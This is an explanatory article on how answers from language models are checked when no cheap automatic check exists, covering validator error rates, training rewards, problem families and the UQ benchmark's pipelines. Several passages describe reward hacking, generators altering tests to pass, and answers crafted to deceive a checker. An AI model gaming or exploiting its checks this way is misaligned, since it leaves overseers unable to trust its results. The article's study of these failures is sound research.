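# Problems without a cheap automatic check, and learned validators as a substitute

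## How an answer is checked, and how a check can err

Some wrong answers from large language models look just like right ones, so anyone who measures a model, relies on its answers or trains it further needs a way to tell them apart. A short program can do this almost instantly for some problems, but no such program exists for many others, including open research questions, proofs in ordinary prose and long reports. Few people can check answers to these problems, and they work slowly, so researchers and AI companies often use a second language model instead. The second model also makes mistakes, which carry over into any measurement, use or training that relies on its judgments.

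### Three answers to check

Some mathematics competition problems have a single number as their final answer, and the organisers keep an answer key. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company used such problems to train a model to reason at length before answering. The model must write its final answer in a fixed format, for example inside a box, and a program compares it with the key.

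Programmers can solve the same task with quite different code, but people can specify in advance how the program should behave. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from public software projects, does this with two groups of tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The first group fails on the faulty code and passes on the repaired code. The second should pass both before and after the repair, so a failure shows that the change broke something else. A proposed change counts as correct only if every test passes.

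In 2021, a user of the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange asked how large the volume of a polyhedron can be if its edges have a total length of one. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes this question among 500 selected from about three million unanswered ones. A language model can readily produce a number and a page of argument for it, but there is no answer key to compare the number with and no test to run.

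For the sum and the program, someone specified beforehand what a correct answer must match, in a form a machine can apply. The comparison takes little compute and does not depend on how persuasive the answer sounds. For the polyhedron, whoever judges the answer has to follow the argument and find any flaw in it.

### Checkers and validators

A checker is a program that decides correctness by fixed rules. It may compare an answer with a key, run a test suite, or verify each step of a proof written in a formal language, as the proof assistant Lean does. A validator is a language model, or a procedure built from several, that judges answers where no checker exists. Published work does not use these terms consistently. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, use "verifier" for answer matching, program execution and model judgement alike, and many other papers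 call the model a "judge". Nie and colleagues chose "validator" because theirs is mainly meant to rule out wrong answers, and they do not expect it to prove an answer right.

Ground truth is whether the answer is in fact correct. A validator's verdict is evidence about ground truth but does not settle it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of economic theory research done with AI agents, states, "A verifier that fails to break a claim does not certify it". A proof that relies on a false lemma passes if the model that wrote it and the model that checks it both treat the lemma as true.

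A validator's pass is weaker evidence on some problems than on others. Nie and colleagues ran a validator over models' answers to their 500 unsolved questions, and at least one answer passed on 144 of them. Human experts examined 91 of the 144 and found correct answers to 10. On the project's public leaderboard, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5 has the most passes, 88, but no confirmed answers, while the same company's o3 Pro has 75 passes and four confirmed answers. GPT-5 ranks first by passes but behind five other models by confirmed answers, though people have checked only part of the material and its count of confirmed answers may rise.

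### Verdict against ground truth

A validator can err in two ways. It can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). The following table compares a validator's verdicts with the ground truth for 100 hypothetical answers.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 16 (true positives) | 24 (false positives) | 40 |
| Rejected | 4 (false negatives) | 56 (true negatives) | 60 |
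| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of answers that are correct before any validation, here 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the validator accepts (24 of 80, or 30%). The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects (4 of 20, or 20%). Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of correct answers that it accepts (16 of 20, or 80%).

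Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, calculated along the row instead of down the column. Here it is 16 of 40, or 40%. This is the figure that matters to a person who sees only the accepted answers, and it is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate. A validator that wrongly accepts only 30% of bad answers may still accept more bad answers than good ones.

The reason is the base rate. Writing *b* for it,

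precision = (recall × *b*) / (recall × *b* + false-positive rate × (1 − *b*)).

Suppose the same validator, with the same two error rates, judges 100 answers to easier problems, and half of them are correct. It accepts 40 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, so its precision is 73%. On harder problems, where only 10 answers in 100 are correct, it accepts 8 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, and its precision drops to 23%. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate. Validators are mainly used on hard problems, where the base rate is low.

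Youden's index, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for medical tests, leaves the base rate out:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

In the table, J is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 on both the easier and the harder problems as long as the error rates don't change. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes what different values of J mean. At 1, the verdicts are perfect. At 0, the validator is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a correct one, so its verdicts carry no information. Below 0, it is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one, and it would be better to reverse its verdicts. A validator that accepts everything, rejects everything or decides by coin toss has a J of 0.

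Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, does not show this. In the invented table the validator is right 72 times in 100, while a rule that rejects every answer would be right 80 times. The same thing happens with real validators. Nie and colleagues tested theirs on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test with known answers, and their percentages imply that 65 of the 500 were correct. The most accurate procedure they list reached 85.4%, while rejecting every answer would have scored 87%. But the procedure accepted 16 of the 65 correct answers and only 24 of the 435 wrong ones, so J was about 0.19. The share of correct answers rose from 13% in the full set to 40% among those accepted. When they asked the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether each answer was correct, it accepted 445 of the 500, and J was 0.02.

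The original papers use other names for these quantities. Statisticians call the true-positive rate "sensitivity" and one minus the false-positive rate "specificity". *Theorist Toolbox* swaps the names of the two errors. It calls an unfounded objection to a sound claim a false positive, because a positive there means that the verifier reported a flaw.

### Checkers err too

A fixed rule can reject a correct answer written in a form that the rule's author didn't anticipate. A program that compares strings of characters will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different, and a rule may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers for mathematics. Precision was above 99%, so an answer that passed was almost certainly right. Recall averaged 86%, so the checkers rejected about one correct answer in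 seven. These figures rely on labels from GPT-4o, which compared each response with the answer key and agreed closely with human annotators on 1,000 examples. Results also depend on a checker's settings. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correctly rewritten answers.

Test suites can reject correct programs and accept incorrect ones. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. It advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal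 from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken too. Some of that benchmark's tests check for details that nobody specified, so correct programs fail (false negatives). Others cover so little of the requested feature that unfinished programs pass (false positives).

Lean can guarantee that a proof establishes the formal statement, but Gupta and Joshi point out that it cannot guarantee the statement expresses the intended problem.

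Checkers and validators can both err, so the difference between them has more to do with how people find the errors. An engineer can read a failed test beside the program, see that the test is wrong, and fix it permanently. Researchers can't find a validator's mistake on an unsolved question this way. To estimate its error rates, they have to try it on other problems whose answers they already know and hope that the rates are similar on unsolved ones.

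### What people do with a verdict

The simplest use of a validator is to report a score. A developer runs a model on a set of questions, has the validator judge the answers, and publishes the share it accepts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe this as common practice in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and show that the share accepted is generally a biased estimate of the share that is correct. In the invented table, a model that is right 20% of the time would get a published score of 40%.

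Verdicts are also used to pick one answer from many. The generator, the model whose answers are being judged, produces perhaps a hundred attempts at a problem, and the user receives one that the validator prefers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, splits the chance of success into two factors: the probability that a correct attempt exists, and the probability of selecting a correct attempt if one exists. More attempts raise the first but do not necessarily raise the second by much. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, repeated attempts by the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually included a correct answer for 98% of the problems. Choosing the most frequent answer, a crude but popular method, was right on only about 43%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already shown that false positives limit the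 accuracy of repeated sampling, however much computing is used.

The most consequential use is as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, receives a number for each attempt, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Where the number comes from a check on correctness, researchers speak of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A popular form of it is group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One round, as Rad and colleagues lay it out, goes like this:

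1. The generator (the "policy", in papers on training) writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A checker or validator scores each one, typically 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. It then adjusts the generator's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

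Suppose the generator writes 16 answers and the checker accepts 4. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. An accepted answer therefore has a larger advantage when the generator usually fails the problem. If the checker accepts all 16 answers, or none, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that problem.

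DeepSeek-AI used groups of 16, with 32 questions in each training step. Over 10,400 steps, its experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model had no human-written solutions to imitate in this stage of training.

None of the four steps refers to ground truth, so if the score is wrong, the update pushes the model just as hard in the wrong direction. With the validator in the invented table, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.3. Only the difference between these averages, which equals J, steers the model towards correct answers. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this kind of validator with a hypothetical verifier that always returns the true reward. A verifier like that is often too expensive or impossible to build, so a cheaper, imperfect one takes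 its place. The generator may then learn to exploit the check's errors instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

DeepSeek-AI kept learned scoring models out of its training on mathematics, code and logic because it had observed that they are prone to reward hacking in long training runs. But it had to use them for general requests, where no rule could score the answer. It used rewards based on human preference only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

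## Which problem families lack a cheap automatic check

Sorting problems into families, each made up of problems of one kind whose answers people can check in the same way, lets us look at what a check on each family would need. This is more useful than dividing problems into those that a fixed rule can score and those that need a learned model, because many tasks don't fit neatly into either group. A web page can load without errors and still look broken, and a laptop can test solutions to some famous unsolved problems in about a second.

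### What a good check needs

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from tasks that are much easier to check than to solve. Solving a sudoku means trying many numbers, but confirming a finished grid is trivial. Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the more verifiable a task is, the more easily people can train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

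- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scalability:** a developer can check many solutions at the same time.
- **Low noise:** the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
- **Continuous reward:** the check can rank many solutions to one problem from better to worse.

As evidence, Wei notes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most benchmarks. But he adds that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. The record of solved benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about tasks without them, because researchers rarely built benchmarks for such tasks.

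*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from Alibaba's language model group, gives a shorter list of three requirements for checking the work of programming agents. Scalability means that developers can cheaply produce enough verdicts for training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intention a verdict reflects. Robustness means that verdicts stay accurate on unusual or adversarial answers, and as the generator improves.

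The team argues that most existing checks meet only two of three criteria: being scalable, faithful to what the user wants, and hard to fool. Unit tests, which are short programs that each test one piece of behaviour, are easy to scale and fairly hard to fool but cover little of what the user wants. Language-model judges are easy to scale and cover more, but a stronger generator can exploit them. Human experts are faithful and hard to fool, but there are too few of them. This comparison overrates the faithfulness of language-model judges on hard questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted most of the wrong answers in the test by Nie and colleagues.

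Robustness is the main thing missing from Wei's list. A check can have low noise on the answers a generator gives today and become unreliable once training rewards the generator for passing it. Together, the two lists suggest four questions to ask of a family:

1. Do competent people agree on what makes an answer correct?
2. What does it cost to check one answer, in time, money and expertise?
3. How often does the check accept wrong answers or reject correct ones?
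4. Do those error rates stay low when a generator is optimised against the check, either by training or by picking the best-scoring of many answers?

A problem family has a cheap automatic check if people agree on the standard, a program can apply it within seconds or minutes, and the check's error rates are low and stay low under optimisation. If any of these conditions fails, the family lacks one. The definition doesn't require continuous reward, which affects how quickly a generator learns, because a pass/fail check can be perfectly reliable.

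### Why a check may be missing

Open research questions have no known answer to check against, and even a known answer is not always enough. A correct proof can take a different route from the known one, so a program can't simply compare the two, and somebody has to read it. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five AI systems ten problems that already had solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty expert reviewers then met for two days to grade the results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems at a total cost of $36, so the grading almost certainly cost far more than the solving.

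Some problems lack a quick check because their outcomes take a long time to appear. In Wei's example, anyone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. In the meantime, a validator can compare the proposal with existing studies, but this only assesses how plausible the benefit is.

Other answers are too long to check quickly. Wei points out that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Papers by AI systems that carry out their own research have the same problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reports that 83% of the 24 such systems it examined had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or execution records, which are needed to reproduce a run. A reader who doubts a result may have to repeat much of the work.

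In programming, a different obstacle is often that nobody has fully stated what the user wants. The Qwen team observes that people often can't describe all their expectations until they see a program fail to meet one. Some of the repair tasks it collected had instructions only a few words long, and others referred to private Slack discussions. Users could say whether the program does what they want, but they seldom do so directly. The team had a language model classify messages from Alibaba's own engineers to a coding assistant. After the opening request, 76.6% of the messages were neutral about the assistant's work, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive.

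Finally, people may not share a standard. Two good designers with all the facts can still disagree about which of two web pages looks better. "False positive" then has no clear meaning, and developers can only measure how often a validator's judgments match people's. The result also depends on whether they compare overall rankings or individual judgments. The Qwen team had language models score 671 web-development tasks with checklists. The resulting ranking of eight generators was close to the human ranking, but the models' judgments matched people's on only 34% to 41% of 15,698 individual comparisons.

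These obstacles need different remedies. More readers help with a long report, and asking the user questions helps with unstated intent, but neither will reveal the long-term effects of a diet. The safety assessment of an AI model faces several of these obstacles at once. Assessors want to know whether the model will cause serious harm in future situations, but they can test only some of those situations and may disagree about how much evidence is enough.

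The table applies the four questions to nine families, as they typically stand.

| Family | Agreed truth? | Cost of a check | Typical errors | Under optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems with an answer key | Yes | Almost nothing once the key exists | Rejects unusual forms of a correct answer; the key may be wrong | Mostly holds, though a right number can follow from wrong reasoning |
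| Open problems that ask for a specific object | Yes | Usually little computing, after experts write the checker | The checker may accept an uninteresting solution | Mostly holds if the checker has no loopholes |
| Repairs to existing software | Mostly | Minutes of computing, after someone writes tests | Narrow tests reject good repairs; thin tests accept bad ones | Weaker: a generator may find the original fix or alter the tests |
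| Proofs in prose | Yes | Hours of an expert's time | The reader misses a subtle gap | Weak if a model is the reader, since wrong proofs can become more convincing |
| Dietary advice | Yes, but only after years | A long trial | Early verdicts mistake plausibility for benefit | Weak: answers can become more plausible without becoming better |
| Front-end design (the visible part of a website) | For function, mostly; for looks, no | Someone has to use the page | Screenshots miss broken menus and animations | Weak if the judge sees only code and screenshots |
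| Long software projects | Partly, because the specification leaves much open | Days of reading and use | Faults remain in parts nobody tried | Weak outside the parts that the check covers |
| Long research reports | For single facts, yes; for overall quality, only partly | Can exceed the cost of writing | False or missing claims go unnoticed | Weak: polish can replace accuracy |
| Safety assessment of an AI model | Disputed | Long expert testing | Tests miss rare or new situations | Weak: a model can pass the tests and still fail elsewhere |

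Ding and colleagues arrange scientific fields by what checks their results. Proof assistants are at the top, followed by program tests and physical experiments, while human judgement, weak signals and a model's own opinion are at the bottom. This order reflects how strong the evidence is, not how easy it is to obtain. A laboratory experiment is better evidence than a model's opinion, but the opinion is available in seconds. Nine systems in their sample ran the whole research cycle without a person, but only one, which predates language-model agents, had outside confirmation of its results during the cycle.

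### Hard to solve but easy to check

Dietary advice is easy to produce and hard to check. The research organisation Epoch AI has a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* describes the first 14. Mathematicians had tried and failed to solve each one, but a program can test any proposed solution.

One problem, added later, is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a 668-by-668 grid in which every entry is +1 or −1 and, for any two different rows, the products of the entries in matching positions add up to zero. The grid has 446,224 entries, so nobody could try every combination. Checking a finished grid means comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes about 149 million multiplications, and a laptop can do that in about a second. In August 2026, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* problem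 set, an Anthropic researcher reported a solution and credited three people and the company's model Claude. Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI.

The Jacobian conjecture shows how the form of a solution affects how easily it can be checked. As Tao (2026) states it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials in several complex variables. It held that if such a map's Jacobian determinant, which describes how the map stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map must reverse it. A proof would have had to cover every such map, but one counterexample was enough to refute the conjecture. Levent Alpöge presented one in three dimensions in July 2026, found with Claude Fable 5, as Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Other mathematicians could check it by calculating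 the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place.

A program can often check that an object has the required properties but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes this limit in its own checkers. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution that the checkers could accept. For those problems, people would still have to read a correct argument that the object doesn't exist.

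A solution that must work for every whole number is also difficult to check. In such cases, Epoch AI asks for an algorithm and tests it on large numbers for which nobody knows a construction. Passing is strong evidence that the algorithm works generally, but it is not a proof. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their checkers could not identify correct solutions reliably enough. One was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one, meaning that a single crossing change would undo it. The problem was precisely stated, and mathematicians had rated a solution as a potential breakthrough.

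Requiring a program to check the solution also affects which problems enter the benchmark. Epoch AI says its problems lean towards combinatorics, number theory and concrete objects, and leave out much of the work of building theories. AI could do well on these problems without doing equally well on the rest of mathematics.

Stating problems in Lean makes more of them automatically checkable, because Lean can also check proofs that cover infinitely many cases. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős and had AI systems try to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four systems solved none, which shows that a problem can have a reliable check long before it has a solution. These results do not refute Wei's prediction that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem with all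 five of his properties, because a pass-or-fail check lacks one of them, continuous reward.

People also still have to confirm that a formal statement means the same as the original problem. In October 2026, OpenAI published AI-written results on 372 open problems, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. A few days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which the paper describes as normal in research mathematics.

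### How preparation and progress move the border

Answers to competition problems are quick to check only because the organisers solved the problems first. Wei recommends this kind of preparation more generally. Once someone has written an answer key or a thorough test suite, each answer takes little effort to check. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous players makes many answers quick to confirm, but someone still has to look up the others.

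Mistakes in the preparation affect every later verdict. Epoch AI also runs an older benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, written and vetted by experts. In June 2026 it released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed.

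Another weakness of test suites is that they cover only what their writers thought to test. The Qwen team takes repair tasks from real changes to public software and keeps a set of tests only if it fails on the faulty program and passes on the repaired one. This confirms that the tests distinguish the two versions, but not that they match the written task. Some tests checked behaviour unrelated to the task, and others required the program to reproduce a typo from the original code. The tests were therefore sometimes a poor proxy for what the user wanted.

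A bad check can make a task look harder than it is. When the Qwen team sorted tasks by how often one of its models solved them, faulty tasks were much more common among those the model never solved. A developer who sees only the failures might blame the model for them.

A task can also look impossible to check because models are too weak at it, even when the check itself is adequate. Suppose a model has to rebuild a published experiment, and an expert lists a dozen things a correct version must do. If every attempt fails almost all of them, the list can't separate better attempts from worse ones, and training on the scores would teach the model nothing. Once models produce partly working versions, the same list can rank them, and it may show steady improvement long before any version works completely.

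This argument applies only if someone can write down the requirements. Better proposals will not make a dietary trial finish sooner or settle a disagreement about taste. Progress can also make checking harder. The Qwen team argues that programming agents now produce complex solutions so easily that verifying them has become harder than producing them. Eventually nearly every answer may pass a given check, including answers that exploit its gaps, so the check would no longer separate good work from bad.

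### Is checking easier than solving?

Using a language model as a validator is more promising if judging an answer takes less ability than producing one. Many people expect that it does, partly because of complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. The class P contains yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, but whether the two classes are the same has been an open question since 1971, as Maier (2026) explains in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. Most researchers believe they differ. If they do, some problems are much easier to check than to solve.

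In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that this shows little about problems in general, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His example from outside NP is that writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general procedure can decide whether any given program will stop. Alan Turing proved this impossibility in 1936, and Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* outlines a proof. One version of the argument supposes that such a procedure exists. Someone could then write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

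Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the checker's task in this example is harder, because the checker has to deal with every possible case while the person writing the program can choose an easy one. He compared the problem to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A 12-inch pile is easy to make and check. If someone presents a pile barely over six inches, the checker can ask for a taller one, just as a checker can reject any program that does not obviously stop.

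Other commenters pointed out that the checker could ask for evidence. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but no fast method is known for confirming, from the result alone, that it is the product of exactly two primes. If the checker also receives the two primes, the check is easy. The difficulty of a validator's task likewise depends on whether it receives only a conclusion or also a proof, sources or test results.

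Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compared finding true statements about a program with checking supplied statements, using the same programs and possible statements for both tasks. They proved that finding is harder, as intuition usually suggests, if there are infinitely many possible statements, but that the two problems are equivalent if there are finitely many.

The Qwen team cites Rice's theorem to support its view that perfect verification is unrealistic. The theorem implies that no program can decide correctly, for all programs, whether they have a given non-trivial property of behaviour. But a check may still be possible for a specific class of programs and inputs, as the newsletter Computer Things notes, so the theorem does not show that any particular project is uncheckable.

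Wentworth replied to Christiano that rejecting unclear cases may not be enough if the author is trying to deceive the checker, because such an author will look for an answer that seems clear but is wrong. He added that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. Christiano replied that delegating work requires only a reasonable chance of catching errors, and that AI could help by pointing them out. A security flaw may be hard to find, but a person can usually recognise it once someone shows where it is. He asked for examples of flaws that stay hard to recognise even then.

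Wentworth replied that a lack of known examples is very weak evidence, because people would mostly miss them even if they were common. Christiano suggested looking for examples in areas where the truth can be settled, such as software that someone can try to attack. He had looked at some results of a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and judged that lay readers could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

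Another commenter raised the separate difficulty that fixing every flaw an AI points out does not show that no others remain. A validator can reject a proof after finding a single error, but to accept the proof it must judge that there are no serious errors. Epoch AI's checkers have a similar limit, since they can confirm that an object exists but not that no such object exists.

In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024), he argued that most things in his house, including his keyboard and refrigerator, had flaws that close study would reveal and that were worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. He expects the same to happen when people delegate AI safety research to AI, so the work may be bad in important ways that nobody knows to look for.

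One commenter replied that a buyer has far less time to examine a product than its maker had to design it, and that the buyer can still benefit from an imperfect product. Wentworth's examples show that judging a product such as a refrigerator can be hard, but the relevant comparison is with building an equally good one, which may be harder.

The theorems also don't cover choosing a refrigerator. Wentworth notes that he could not write a formal test for which refrigerator best serves his long-term values, because he does not understand those values well enough. Another commenter adds that this is not a computational problem, since nobody can describe a procedure that would solve it even with unlimited computing power. The same is true of any family of problems in which people have not agreed on a standard or stated what they want.

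Even where checking is easier than solving, a validator can be too inaccurate to use, especially on hard problems, where few answers are correct. Researchers therefore have to measure how well a model judges answers in each problem family, as well as how well it produces them.

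## Validators built by prompting language models

A developer can turn a general language model into a validator by writing instructions for judging an answer, without training the model further. The developer can also ask for several verdicts, split the job into steps or combine different models. Nie and colleagues tried many such designs for UQ, their benchmark of 500 unsolved questions, and published error rates for each.

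### Choosing questions that nobody has answered

The researchers began with unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites and used fixed rules to remove about 99% of them. A question had to be at least two years old and have many views and upvotes but no answers, which makes it less likely that people had overlooked it. GPT-4o then attempted the remaining 33,916 questions. Another model, o4-mini, estimated how likely each attempt was to be correct and how likely experts were to solve the question. It also rejected questions that were unclear, subjective or impossible to answer. This left 7,685 questions. The researchers mostly took the most upvoted ones from the busiest sites and chose by hand from smaller sites.

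More than 60% of the final set comes from two mathematics sites, and many of these questions require a proof. Another 35 questions come from a science fiction site, where users often describe a half-remembered story and ask for its title. The unsolved questions therefore include both research problems and questions that might only need a long search.

### Nine verdicts on one answer

The simplest validator in the study just asks a model whether the answer is correct. The default one puts each answer through three stages:

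1. **Cycle consistency:** a model reads only the answer and infers what the question was. The validator compares this with the real question, to catch answers that have drifted to another topic.
2. **Fact and logic check:** the validator looks for false statements, calculation errors and faulty reasoning. Its instructions tell it to accept a doubtful statement unless the statement contains a clear error.
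3. **Correctness:** the validator works out at least a partial solution of its own and compares the answer with it. It should reject incomplete answers and answers that merely call the problem open.

Each stage produces three verdicts, and an answer moves on only if all three are favourable. An accepted answer has therefore received nine favourable verdicts in a row.

A validator can get several verdicts from one model either by repeated sampling, which repeats the question from scratch each time, or by iterated reflection, which prompts the model to reconsider the verdict it has just given. The paper's main text and published transcripts show the default pipeline using reflection, although the caption of the results table describes repeated sampling. Both methods can catch an occasional mistake, but they don't help much if the model misunderstands the subject in the same way every time.

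In one transcript, o3 wrote a five-part proof about whether a certain quantity varies continuously. The proof passed the first stage but failed the fact and logic check. One step assumed that functions equal to zero outside a bounded region can approximate any bounded continuous function to within any given error everywhere. The constant function 1 is a counterexample, because every such approximation is off by 1 outside its bounded region. A human reviewer agreed with the verdict. In another transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered a question about the first overland road from Sweden to Finland. The answer failed at the third stage because it gave no sources and no date more precise than the 17th or 18th century.

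### Error rates on questions with known answers

These transcripts show that the validator can find real errors, but not how often it misses them. To estimate that, the researchers used a surrogate dataset, in which problems with known answers stand in for problems without them. They chose Humanity's Last Exam because it is similarly hard and varied. They removed the multiple-choice questions, drew 500 of the rest at random, and had five models answer 100 each. The validators did not see the correct answers.

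The table gives the main results. The last column is Youden's index, calculated from the published percentages.

| Validator | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every answer | 87.0% | None accepted | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plain prompt | 21.6% | 13.3% | 90.8% | 0.02 |
| o3-mini, plain prompt | 24.0% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 0.10 |
| o3, plain prompt | 58.1% | 20.7% | 78.5% | 0.34 |
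| o3, correctness prompt, one verdict | 70.6% | 22.0% | 50.0% | 0.24 |
| o3, correctness prompt, majority of three | 72.6% | 26.9% | 64.6% | 0.38 |
| o3, correctness prompt, five out of five | 83.8% | 26.5% | 13.8% | 0.08 |
| o3, three-stage pipeline | 81.7% | 31.0% | 34.4% | 0.23 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both pipelines must accept | 85.4% | 40.0% | 24.6% | 0.19 |

Rejecting everything would have been more accurate than using any of the validators, so the accuracy column mostly shows how strict each one is. Replacing the plain prompt with the pipeline raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 21.6% to 73.2% but lowered its recall from 91% to 16%.

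The two-model pipeline has the highest precision, but the majority of three verdicts from o3 has the highest Youden's index (J), and even the plain prompt to o3 has a higher J than both pipelines. The rankings differ because J is the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates, while precision depends on their ratio. The two-model pipeline accepted correct answers about 4.5 times as often as wrong ones, compared with only about 1.8 times for the plain prompt to o3. A strict pipeline therefore suits a reviewer with little time, but a simpler validator may be better when it is important not to lose correct answers.

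The samples in these comparisons are small. The two-model pipeline accepted only 40 answers, so the 95% confidence interval for its precision is about 26% to 55%, which overlaps with the interval for the o3 pipeline.

Developers also can't make these validators stricter in a predictable way. Raising the threshold of a classifier that outputs a probability usually increases precision and lowers recall. But when Nie and colleagues increased the number of rounds in the o3 pipeline from three to five, precision fell from 31% to 26% and recall from 34% to 25%. A debate between three models had 25% precision and 35% recall.

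The researchers also compared the validator with human reviewers on 25 of the unsolved questions. For three of the four models tested, both rejected every answer, so a validator that rejected everything would have agreed with the reviewers just as often. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the validator accepted three answers and the reviewers accepted one. They agreed on 92% of its answers, while a validator that rejected everything would have agreed with the reviewers on 96%. The test shows that the validator is strict on such questions but provides almost no evidence about whether it can recognise a correct answer.

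### Favouritism and unstable rankings

Validators may also treat some models' answers more leniently than others'. Nie and colleagues compared the share of each model's answers that a validator accepted with the share that was correct. With simple prompts, Gemini overrated its own answers far more than those of other models. OpenAI's reasoning models overrated one another's answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet overrated every model's answers. One possible reason is that models with similar training make similar mistakes, so they fail to detect them in each other's answers.

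The three-stage o3 pipeline largely removed this bias, in that it accepted only slightly more answers than were correct. But its individual verdicts were still often wrong. The published percentages imply that it accepted about 71 answers, of which about 49 were wrong, and rejected about 42 correct ones, so the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

UQ tested whether validators that get the scores wrong can still rank models correctly. It ranked five models with six validators of different strengths. Only the o3 pipeline reproduced the true order, and four of the five models came first under at least one validator. The true order is unknown for unsolved questions, so nobody can tell which validator to trust. UQ's public leaderboard therefore ranks models by answers that people have confirmed.

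The model that answers questions best may not be the best validator. For example, o3 answered fewer of the exam questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but judged answers more accurately when both received a simple prompt.

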